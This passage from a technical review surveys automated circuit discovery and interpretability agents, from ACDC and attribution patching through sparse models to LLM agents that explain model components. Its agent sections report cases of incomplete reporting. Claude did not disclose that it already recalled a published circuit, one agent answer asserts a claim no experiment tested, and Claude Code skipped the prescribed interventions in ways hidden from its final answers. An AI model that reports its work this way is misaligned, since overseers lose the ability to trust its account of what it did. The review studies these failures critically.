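Here $G$ is the full model, $H$ is the circuit so far, and the sum runs over every possible next token $y$. The result is zero when the circuit and the model give identical probabilities, and it grows as they diverge.

The algorithm starts with the whole graph and visits the nodes in order from output to input. At each node it removes one incoming edge at a time, which turns $H$ into $H_{\text{new}}$, and makes the removal permanent if

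$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau$$

Otherwise it puts the edge back. The researcher chooses the threshold $\tau$, and a higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Suppose a tiny model has an early head A and a later head B, with three edges to test. The figures are invented, and the threshold is 0.05:

| Edge | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Increase | Decision |
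|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Keep |
| A to output | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Remove |
| A to B | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.58 | Keep |

ACDC tests the edges into the output before it tests the edge from A to B. It removes the direct edge from A to the output, so in the resulting circuit A affects the output only through B. With a threshold of 0.01 it would have kept all three edges, and with 0.6 it would have kept only the edge from B to the output.

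Redundant components cause trouble for this procedure too. If two heads both send the right name to the output and either one is enough, ACDC drops the first one it tests because removing it changes almost nothing, then keeps the second because removing both would ruin the answer. The resulting circuit works, but it omits a head that the model uses, and the order of testing determines which one. Conmy and colleagues report that the order affected their results on one task.

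### How much of the hand-found circuits ACDC recovered

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours that people had already explained. In one, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues encoded that circuit as 262 edges, so ACDC returned about a quarter of it.

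On the indirect object task, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. The run took eight minutes on one graphics processor, with a simplified graph and 50 prompts from a single sentence template. The nine heads were enough to do the task, but they did not include the heads that push against the right answer, which Wang and colleagues had also found. ACDC recovered those only at a much lower threshold, at which it kept 443 edges and several heads that the hand study had not identified.

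A fuller comparison tries many thresholds and asks how well each method separates edges in the hand-found circuit from the rest. The score is AUC, as in *CoSy*, so a perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Conmy and colleagues adapted two older pruning methods for comparison, Subnetwork Probing from 2021 and a method for ranking heads from 2019. The last column shows ACDC with each task's own measure of success in place of the KL divergence:

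| Task | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | Head ranking | ACDC with the task's own measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.589 |
| Later years | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.461 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.972 |

ACDC did best on all three tasks with the KL divergence, but with the other measure its results on two of them were either worse than guessing or only slightly better. Conmy and colleagues say that the method is not robust. A researcher studying a new behaviour has no hand-found circuit against which to check which measure is right.

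The hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard. For the documentation task, in which a small model fills in a variable's name, ACDC's circuit had 34 edges and the hand-found one had 37. ACDC found a head that the original researchers had added later to improve their circuit, and left out two heads they had included that turned out to be irrelevant to the task. Some of ACDC's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the hand-found circuits.

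### Attribution patching

ACDC runs the model once for every edge it tests, which is slow for large models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) used an existing technique, attribution patching, to estimate the effect of every edge at once.

Let $L$ be a measure of how well the model does the task. An edge carries the value $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the original prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one. Exact patching runs the model with the second value in place of the first and records the change in $L$. Attribution patching predicts that change from the slope of $L$ at the original value:

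$$\Delta L\approx(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Two forward passes, one for each prompt, give all the values $e_{\text{clean}}$ and $e_{\text{corr}}$, and one backward pass gives the slopes for every edge. In GPT-2 small, each pair of prompts therefore needs three passes instead of about 32,000. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effect and chooses how many to keep.

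The estimate is exact only if $L$ changes linearly. Suppose an edge carries 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the slope of $L$ at 2 is −0.4. The estimated change in $L$ is 3 × −0.4 = −1.2, but if $L$ levels off between 2 and 5, the real change may be only −0.6.

Syed and colleagues found errors of about this size. On the documentation task, the estimates were typically about twice the true effects and only weakly related to them ($R^2 = 0.27$). The method also fails if $L$ is the KL divergence from the original model. That divergence is at its minimum of zero before anything changes, so every slope is zero and every edge seems irrelevant. Syed and colleagues therefore used each task's own measure.

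Attribution patching matched the circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks, while ACDC with the KL divergence did best on the third. A method can rank edges well without measuring each effect accurately, as long as the important edges tend to get large scores. On the indirect-object task, only six edges outside the circuit found by hand had absolute scores above 0.25.

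Attribution patching does save computation, but Syed and colleagues overstate the saving when they write that the number of passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. ACDC tests each edge at most once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. They recommend using attribution patching to discard most edges and ACDC to check the rest. This combination did better on the documentation task than attribution patching alone.

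Later researchers have tried to correct the straight-line estimate. A variant called EAP-IG averages slopes at several points between the original and corrupted values. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes. These methods mainly save computing time. ACDC had already automated this step, so the need to save labour does little to explain the later improvements.

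### Circuits in InceptionV1 again

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* notes in its abstract that most discoveries of circuits in vision models had required close study of single units and a lot of human labour. Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues wanted a method that would scale, and they tested theirs on InceptionV1.

ACDC starts from a model output, such as a name. But many of the circuits that Olah's group studied end at a neuron in the middle of the network, such as a curve detector, which has no neatly corresponding output. Rajaram and colleagues therefore let the user specify a visual concept with a few example images. Their software then traces which units in one layer drive the units that represent the concept in the next. According to Rajaram's poster on the project, the score for each connection combines an activation, which shows whether a unit is relevant to the images, with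 a gradient, which shows how strongly it affects the later unit. The software uses these scores to refine the circuit repeatedly.

*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) includes two tests on InceptionV1. In one, the method traces a car circuit of the kind *Zoom In* had described, in which windows and wheels combine to form a car. The other uses a version of the network fine-tuned on CatFish, a dataset of composite images that the researchers built so that simple circuits could recognise them. The researchers knew in advance which simpler concepts made up each class, and by intervening on the circuits they found that their method recovered these relationships.

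The researchers could corrupt the connections between two layers of a circuit, or remove all its neurons, and see how the network behaved. This is a stronger test than Summit's, which counted strong contributions without removing anything. They also removed circuits to protect CLIP from misleading text placed in images. But a dataset designed around simple circuits is a favourable case, so it does not show how well the method would work on the roughly 70% of InceptionV1 that Olah's group had not understood.

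*Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, 2025) describes Rajaram and colleagues' method as an extension of the connectivity-based approach of Olah's group, so it descends fairly directly from hand analysis. Other methods change the unit of analysis. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) looks for concepts in each layer without supervision, then measures the connections between them across the whole network. Kwon objects that these concepts do not match the network's own structure, which makes it hard to tell exactly where a concept arises.

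### What the search leaves to people

All these algorithms return a list of parts and connections, but no description of what the parts compute. The researchers could recognise the nine heads ACDC found for the indirect-object task as heads that copy names only because Wang and colleagues had already studied them. If ACDC had come first, the researchers would have known those heads only by their layer and position.

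People also have to set up the search by choosing the behaviour, the prompts, the corrupted prompts and the size of the units. Conmy and colleagues found that the results were very sensitive to the corrupted prompts. The choice of units can also hide part of the mechanism. In the documentation task, one attention head does two different jobs at different places in the text. Researchers working by hand had noticed this, but ACDC could not separate the two jobs because it treated the head as a single node.

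The *CircuitKIT* library (2026) combines thirteen search algorithms and turns a user's dataset into a search task, so researchers don't have to write new code for each dataset. They still have to choose what goes in the dataset and interpret the results. Language-model agents now attempt the interpretation too. However, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 cites published work on the indirect-object circuit, so famous circuits are a doubtful test of these agents.

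### Circuits made of features, and the hours they take

An attention head or a layer of neurons is a very large unit to explain. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues built sparse feature circuits, whose nodes are features from sparse autoencoders. These features are easier to label, but according to Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, explaining a model's behaviour this way takes thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges. At five minutes per node, reading a circuit with 2,000 nodes would take 167 hours, not counting the edges.

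Anthropic's attribution graphs each explain a single prompt, which keeps the reading manageable. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace the layers of neurons in an 18-layer language model with a "cross-layer transcoder", a network that learns to imitate those layers using sparse features, much as a sparse autoencoder imitates a layer's activations. Software then traces how the features active on a prompt influence one another and the output, producing a graph that people can simplify, label and test.

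When Anthropic announced this work in March 2025, it said that understanding the circuits still took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If each attempt takes three hours, whether or not it succeeds, they need about 12 hours for each prompt they understand.

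Analysing an attribution graph takes far less time than the months that Olah's group spent on curve detectors, but the result is narrower. The curve study explained how a family of neurons behaves on any image, whereas an attribution graph explains one response to one prompt, so each new prompt needs its own graph. Gao and colleagues say this limit comes from the method, because the connections between features are too noisy to read without a particular prompt to filter them. They also point out that the graphs do not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do.

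The replacement model is another source of doubt, because a graph might describe how the transcoder gets the answer rather than how the original model does. Anthropic's researchers therefore built validation tools alongside the graphs. Checking a graph adds to the work of reading it, much as scoring neuron descriptions takes more work than writing them.

### Testing whether the circuits are faithful

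Early comparisons of methods relied on a few circuits found by hand, and no such circuit exists for a new behaviour. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) proposed a common standard, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. One part tests how well a method finds the components and connections that matter for a task. Researchers submit either circuits of several sizes or scores from which to build them. As *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains, the benchmark measures how faithful each circuit is and takes the area under the resulting curve. A method therefore can't score well through one lucky choice of threshold.

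Attribution methods performed best on this part of the benchmark, along with methods that use gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. In the shared task, a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods also helped, as did dropping components whose effect on the model was unstable. Both techniques should be useful to researchers who cannot tell in advance which method suits their task.

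The benchmark's other part tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable that the task depends on. Researchers change the proposed representation and check whether the model's behaviour changes as it should. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which is supervised, so someone has to specify the variable beforehand. Paulo and colleagues had found that features were much easier to describe than neurons, but the benchmark results suggest that this does not necessarily make them better places to intervene.

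### MechRL: learning how to search

ACDC and attribution patching start from scratch for each new behaviour. Khadka (2026) asked in *MechRL* whether software could learn a search procedure once and reuse it. Khadka accepts that manual analysis does not scale, but MechRL addresses a different waste, the repeated computation by automatic methods.

MechRL trains a policy, a network that chooses actions, by reinforcement learning. The policy sees a graph of GPT-2 small and removes connections in steps. It can cut one, three, ten or thirty edges at once, cut all the edges leaving one component, or stop. After each cut, the software runs the model and calculates the circuit's faithfulness:

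$$f=1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{D_{\text{cut}}}$$

The faithfulness score is based on the ratio of the divergence between the model and the current circuit to the divergence with every edge removed. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's predictions exactly, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. The policy receives a reward for removing edges and a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target.

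Khadka trained one policy on 12 behaviours, four versions each of the indirect-object, later-year and documentation tasks. The policy was then tested, with no further training, on seven new behaviours, such as choosing the right pronoun or completing an acronym. People had already identified circuit components for six of the seven, and in each case the policy's circuit contained most or all of them, for example 11 of 12 for matching a verb to its subject. However, the circuits were often large. For a simple syllogism, the policy kept 1,175 edges with a faithfulness of 0.83. After 80 rounds of extra training on that behaviour, it kept 290 with a faithfulness of 0.92.

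The next table gives the number of edges in each method's circuit, with faithfulness in brackets. The aim was to reach 0.9. For the last three behaviours, which were new to the policy, the MechRL figures include the extra training:

| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later years | 84 (0.94) | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Indirect objects | 211 (0.90) | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
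| Pronouns | 67 (0.94) | 100 (0.98) | 390 (0.99) |
| Simple syllogism | 108 (0.93) | 3,000 (just under 0.90) | 290 (0.92) |
| Capital cities | 113 (0.72) | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

In Khadka's comparison, ACDC returned the smallest circuit that reached the target for nine of the ten behaviours. EAP-IG used by far the least compute and did well when a behaviour depended on a few strong connections, but it needed most of the edges when the mechanism was more spread out. MechRL was not the best method on either compute or circuit size, as Khadka acknowledges.

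The trained policy's advantage should be that it can be reused, but it would have to find circuits for roughly 100 behaviours before it saved any computation overall. ACDC needed about 8,300 passes through the model per behaviour on average, and the trained policy about 2,500, but training the policy took around 600,000. The estimate of 100 behaviours assumes no extra training, which takes about 40,000 passes for each new behaviour, more than ACDC needs to search from scratch.

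MechRL also relies partly on attribution patching, which first reduces the graph from about 32,000 edges to the 3,000 that the policy can choose from. Khadka had to leave out one well-known behaviour, in which the model continues a repeated sequence, because a faithful circuit for it required about 16,000 candidate edges. The policy still improved on its starting point. For nine of the ten behaviours, its circuit was at least as faithful as one made of the same number of top-ranked edges.

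None of this shortens the human part of the job. Khadka writes that MechRL automates the search for circuits but not their interpretation, and a faithful circuit with 1,123 edges is hard to interpret. The size of a circuit matters more to the person reading it than the number of passes it took to find.

### Training models whose circuits are small

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, including Rajaram, reported an attempt to make the circuits themselves smaller by training language models in which almost all the weights are zero. After every training step, software keeps only the largest weights in each part of the model and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with a normal model, and the number of weights kept falls gradually. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 survives, so each neuron has only a few connections. Their stated motive was to produce circuits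 that people could fully understand, rather than to save labour.

Researchers trained sparse models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, software searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it. On average, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The nodes are also much smaller than ACDC's, and each edge is a single weight rather than a connection between whole heads or layers.

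One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation, but not when they removed the circuit's own nodes.

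Gao and colleagues spent "roughly a researcher-day of work" understanding each of three circuits. They removed unnecessary nodes that the software had missed, described the remaining ones, and tested these descriptions with activation patching. At that pace, all 20 tasks would take one researcher about four working weeks. This is probably an underestimate, because they chose three circuits that seemed simple.

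The day's work also produced enough understanding of a second circuit to predict when the model would fail. This circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause the model to leave out the second bracket. Their tests confirmed this, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

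This approach lowers $c$, the time needed for each explanation in the formula for analysis time, without having a machine write the explanation. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them easy to interpret, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. An organisation that wants to understand a large model it already has therefore cannot just train a sparse replacement.

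Gao and colleagues tried to get around this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. They changed the part of the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that sparse models could be used to study one important behaviour of a larger model, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than studying everything it does.

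Weight sparsity may also make individual weights easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models do not remove the need for automation. Gao and colleagues expect that even under optimistic assumptions, circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large, and that people might need automated interpretability to make sense of them. They think sparse training and automated interpretability suit each other, because simple parts may be easier for software to explain, as they are for people. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, as Hendrycks and Hiscott argue. In that case, neither sparser training nor a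 faster search would produce a circuit that people could understand.

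## Agents that run the interpretability experiments, 2023–2026

Interpretability agents are language models with access to software tools, designed to both describe the parts of a model and test those descriptions. An agent proposes what a neuron or attention head does, chooses an experiment, and revises its hypothesis based on the result. This automates part of the third job, checking. By contrast, the circuit-finding algorithms identify which parts of a model matter without explaining them, and the labelling methods describe the parts but follow a procedure fixed in advance for any tests they run.

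### Known functions and vision neurons

Two early projects came from an overlapping group of researchers, some of whom had also built MILAN. FIND, a 2023 benchmark by Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues, gives an agent a function it can run but whose code it cannot see. The agent tries inputs, looks at the outputs and writes a description of the function. The researchers built the functions, so they know the right answers, which nobody knows for a neuron in a trained network. Agents often worked out a function's overall behaviour but missed details that applied only to some inputs.

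MAIA, published by Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues in 2024, is an agent that runs experiments on neurons in vision models. It can generate new images and edit existing ones to see how a neuron's activation changes. This would help with neuron 3b:379 in InceptionV1, the curve detector that is easy to mistake for a clock detector, because an agent could quickly check whether it responds to clocks or curves by generating a square clock and a curved road. MAIA's descriptions were about as good as those of human experts and generally better than MILAN's, which come from a single pass over a fixed set of images.

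The 2026 agent studies mostly concern language models. The three described below all give human labour as a motive, but none cites *Zoom In*.

### One attention head, from first guess to final label

The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* starts with a circuit that has already been found. A researcher gives it a task, 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and the agent has to work out what each component does. It runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.1 and has three main tools. The first shows where an attention head attends. The second, the logit lens, shows which words a component's output would make most likely if the model stopped there. The third is activation patching.

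In each round, the agent reviews its latest results, writes down several competing hypotheses and proposes experiments to tell them apart. Its instructions require some patching, since the other two tools show only correlations. It stops when it judges that the evidence favours one hypothesis over the others. A typical component took 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls.

In one investigation, it studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which is part of the indirect-object circuit. The first results showed that, at the end of a sentence about Gregory giving something to someone, the head put 81% of its attention on the other person, Joseph. The logit lens showed that the head also strongly favoured "Joseph" as the next word.

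The agent suggested five explanations: the head might find the recipient of a gift, pick out whoever was not acting, whatever the verb, favour the first of two names, follow a simple rule about position, or combine grammar with the meaning of "give". To distinguish them, the agent wrote new sentences. Some used other verbs, as in "Sarah talked to", some reversed the order of the names, and others had three people. The agent also replaced the head's output with its output on a different sentence.

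In its final answer, the agent described a head that finds the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name after "to". It reported that the head failed with companies and other non-human things, and that disabling it lowered the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. This broadly matches Wang and colleagues' explanation that it is one of the heads that copy the remaining name to the output.

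The agent's answer also contains faults that a human reviewer would need to catch. It includes the claim that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of the experiments could show. It omits the earlier heads that direct this head's attention away from the repeated name. The agent studies each component separately, and its patching tool measures effects only on the model's output, so it can miss the connections between components in a circuit.

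### How well the answers matched human explanations

The researchers tried this agent on six circuits that people had already analysed, ranging from eight to 64 components. After the agent had described every component, Claude sorted the descriptions into groups with a shared function. GPT-5, used as a judge, then matched each description to one of the human explanations for that circuit. The researchers also compared the groups with those in the original studies.

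The agent often agreed with the human analysts, though rarely completely. It made fourteen tool calls per component, but overall it scored no better than a one-shot system, in which the same model explained each component from a fixed set of experimental results.

Part of the reason may be that the test is too coarse to show one. The judge picks the closest match from two to seven explanations, so a description with several wrong details can still count as correct. In the circuit for choosing a later year, humans sorted the components into only two groups, one with all eight attention heads and the other with all four layers of neurons. Sorting by component type would therefore give a perfect result without any experiment.

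The score also doesn't measure how a system reached its answer. The agent had tested its ideas on sentences it had not seen before, which the one-shot system could not do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reasonably treats this as a real advantage of the agent, but the advantage is hard to value because it never shows up in the accuracy of the answers.

### When the human explanation is doubtful

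An agent that disagrees with a published analysis may be right. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous token. The agent did not consistently find this in its experiments, so the researchers checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

A larger problem appeared in a circuit that keeps track of which object is in which box. The original study grouped 40 heads together and described them all as fetching the correct object. The researchers tested the 40 heads on 500 examples. For 28 of them, the correct object received the most attention less than half the time, and for one head the figure was 2%. These 28 labels may still be correct, because a head can contribute without attending mostly to the correct object. But the description fits some heads much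 better than others, and an agent that noticed these differences would receive a lower score for doing so.

The same weakness affected the evaluation of ACDC, because some of its apparent mistakes may have been errors in the hand-found circuits it was compared with. The problem is more serious for agents, because describing what a component does takes more judgement than listing the components in a circuit. Two careful analysts could correctly describe the same head at different levels of detail.

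### When the agent may already know the answer

Agreement with published findings can also mislead, because a model may recall them from training. Claude Opus 4.1 had evidently learned about the indirect-object circuit from Wang and colleagues' famous study. Asked about the circuit without tools or internet access, it named the types of head and gave their positions. The answer reprinted in the paper puts 16 of the circuit's 18 heads in the right groups. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the study.

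This would have been easy to miss. During the investigations, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, although one from the one-shot system used "name mover", a term coined by Wang and colleagues. Its answers were also imperfect, which one might not expect from a model that was copying.

A model can also guess a circuit's mechanism without remembering the published result. Claude said it did not know the study of objects in boxes, but from a single example it sketched a mechanism much like the published one. In its sketch, attention heads would link each object to its box, find the box mentioned in the question and copy the object to the last position. Only a few such circuits have been published, and their tasks are simple enough that the mechanism can be guessed from the task. Casper criticised studies by people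 for the same reason in 2023.

To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, the researchers corrupted the results. They shuffled the numbers from each tool and mixed them with the real ones:

$$\text{shown result}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{real result}+\alpha\times\text{shuffled result}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, Claude sees the real results, and when it is 1, Claude sees only noise. If Claude were reciting from memory, the noise should not have lowered its accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so Claude did depend on the evidence, though accuracy barely changed below 0.7.

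The stability at lower levels could come from Claude's memory of the circuit, but it could also come from careful reading of the data. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the right name and $\alpha$ is 0.6. The right name then gets about 0.35, while a random token gets about 0.52. The random token looks more important on a single prompt, but it changes from prompt to prompt while the right name recurs, so a careful reader could recover the pattern from ten prompts. The experiment rules out pure recitation on this circuit, but it doesn't measure how much Claude's memory helped it interpret ambiguous results.

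Testing agents against published human analyses is a problem for anyone hoping to save labour, because those analyses take a lot of work to produce. There are also few of them, and the best known are the least useful as tests. New analyses written to test agents will also become less useful once they enter the training data of later models.

### Scoring without a human answer

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes a score that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same thing, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. The researchers swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and, separately, the weights that determine what it writes (OV). They measure how much each swap changes the model's predictions, using a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), and define the distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ as

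$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\Big)$$

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. For a head whose average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, it is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the researchers average this over all the heads. The results for three of the five circuits they scored were:

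| Circuit | Random groups | Human groups | Agent, average | One-shot system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The human experts' groups beat random ones every time, which supports the measure. The agent's groups usually scored in between, and again the agent did not consistently beat the one-shot system. On coloured objects, the experts' groups scored only 0.02 and had no lead either. Results also varied a lot between runs, so the score could be used to pick the best of several.

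But the score depends only on which heads an explanation groups together, not on how it describes them. An agent that grouped the name-copying heads correctly but described them as comma detectors would get a perfect score. The researchers present the method as a proof of concept, and people would still have to check the descriptions.

### Circuits built from programs

Another way to avoid the problem is to test agents on systems built so that the correct explanation is already known, as FIND did. Khan, Kohli and colleagues did this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026), using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. Because each component implements a known step, they could write a reference description for each of the 163 components.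 They left out two networks that perform the indirect-object task, in case the agents remembered it.

The HyVE agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network. It is allowed up to three hypotheses per component and up to five attempts to run its code at each stage. Afterwards it assigns the component one of five role tags, writes a short description and infers what task the whole circuit performs.

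One circuit calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Its first layer of neurons produced very different outputs for "x" and for other letters, while the outputs for the other letters were nearly identical. From this, HyVE correctly hypothesised that the layer detects "x". It then ran a sound test of the hypothesis by replacing the layer's output for an "x" with the output for a "c", and the final answer changed almost exactly as if the letter itself had changed.

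HyVE did less well on the next attention head. It correctly reported that the head computes the running fraction, but wrongly added that the head attends mainly to the "x" positions. The head attends equally to every earlier position and averages the values there. HyVE planned only one test, which was to replace the head's output with its average. That can show whether the head matters, but it could not distinguish the two accounts because both predict the same answer.

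Khan and colleagues compared four language models as the agent's engine. Two of the four, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also acted as judges. They graded the descriptions as wrong, partly correct or correct, which count as 0, 0.5 and 1. The lower grade stood, so neither judge could raise its own score alone:

| Model | Right role tag | Description score | Right overall task | Code that ran without error |
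|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores overstate performance. Three of the five tags apply only to layers of neurons, and the other two only to attention heads. Always choosing the most common tag for each type would be right 64% of the time, so Qwen's 67% shows little skill beyond that. The description scores are more informative, and even the best average is only slightly above "partly correct".

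The researchers also checked by hand where investigations of 17 components failed. For the three stronger models, the first hypothesis nearly always followed from the agent's observations, and problems arose later, in designing and running the tests. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code crashed. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were more often indirect or incomplete. Human graders agreed only moderately about what counts as a good test, so the ranking of test designs is less certain than the crash counts.

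That is weak evidence against Casper's view that coming up with hypotheses is the hardest part. The programs are short and the agent sees examples of their inputs and outputs, whereas Casper was worried about problems whose solution nobody could write down.

### Do the experiments help?

Khan and colleagues tested this by removing the validation stage and keeping the first hypothesis. The share of overall tasks identified correctly fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. The experiments therefore improved the answers in this test, at least for models that could carry them out. Component descriptions worsened only slightly, by 0.01 to 0.07.

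They also ran Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, on 31 of the circuits with the same information but no prescribed workflow. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, 77% of the time. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation, and in four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network, differences that an auditor could not have detected from the final answers alone.

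The most useful test was on a real model. Khan and colleagues took ten components that other researchers had linked to adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, worked out their roles with their own experiments, and asked HyVE to explain them. They deliberately included four components that look important but have little effect. Three people rated the results:

| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
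|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had been the best at identifying tasks in the artificial circuits but was by far the worst here. It often treated a component whose output correlated with the answer as a cause of the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the agents firmly, but the reversal is a good reason not to choose an agent for a large model based on its score on small ones. The researchers conclude that agents are currently most useful as assistants, and that reviewers should still be able to see failed or unfinished experiments.

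### Finding neurons that people had found by hand

All the agents above start with a component that someone has already chosen, but finding the right feature among millions is a substantial task too. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) presents InterpAgent, a system that attempts both to find features and to explain them. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, one part of the system compares activations on Spanish prompts with those on other prompts and ranks the features that differ most. Another part explains them.

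To test its hypothesis about a feature, the explainer agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs them all and revises the hypothesis. For one feature in Google's Gemma 2, a one-shot label was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, the agent concluded that the feature responds to informal French.

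Single examples like this are more convincing than the overall result. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked each one-shot label against four revised versions on seven measures. A revised version came first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini. But with four revised versions and one original, a revised one would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. On that basis, Gemini's revisions made no difference, Claude's helped a little, if at all, and GPT-4o mini's original label won more often than chance predicts. A fairer test would compare the original with the final revision alone.

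Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared their system with hand analysis on one of the sparse models that Gao and colleagues had trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues had identified by hand four important first-layer neurons in the circuit that closes quoted text. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando wrote 100 prompts for each of 16 features of Python, including single and double quotation marks, and had their system search the layer's 4,096 neurons. It found two of the four. One was the top neuron for double quotation marks, and the other ranked high for single ones.

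The system missed one neuron because that neuron fires for both kinds of quotation mark and so does not distinguish between the prompts. It missed the other because the neuron's distinctive behaviour appeared in a signal that the system didn't measure. Someone could have changed the search to account for both problems, but only after understanding the circuit.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando say their system cut the work from about a day of a researcher's time to under two minutes, but the system did less. Gao and colleagues used their day to explain a whole circuit and test the explanation, while the system's search returned two neurons and did not show how they were connected. People had also chosen categories that separated the two kinds of quotation mark, so they had already supplied much of what there was to discover. The result does show that software can quickly narrow 4,096 neurons down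 to a few worth studying.

The explainer was then tried on the top neuron in 14 of the 16 categories. Its hypotheses predicted the neurons' responses with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The results do not include accuracy for the two neurons that people had found by hand.

### What an investigation costs

Few of these studies report costs, and they count different things. The figures for Khan and colleagues below divide their totals by the 163 components:

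| Study and model | Tokens | Money | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pitfalls*, Claude Opus 4.1, per component | No figure | No figure | No figure |
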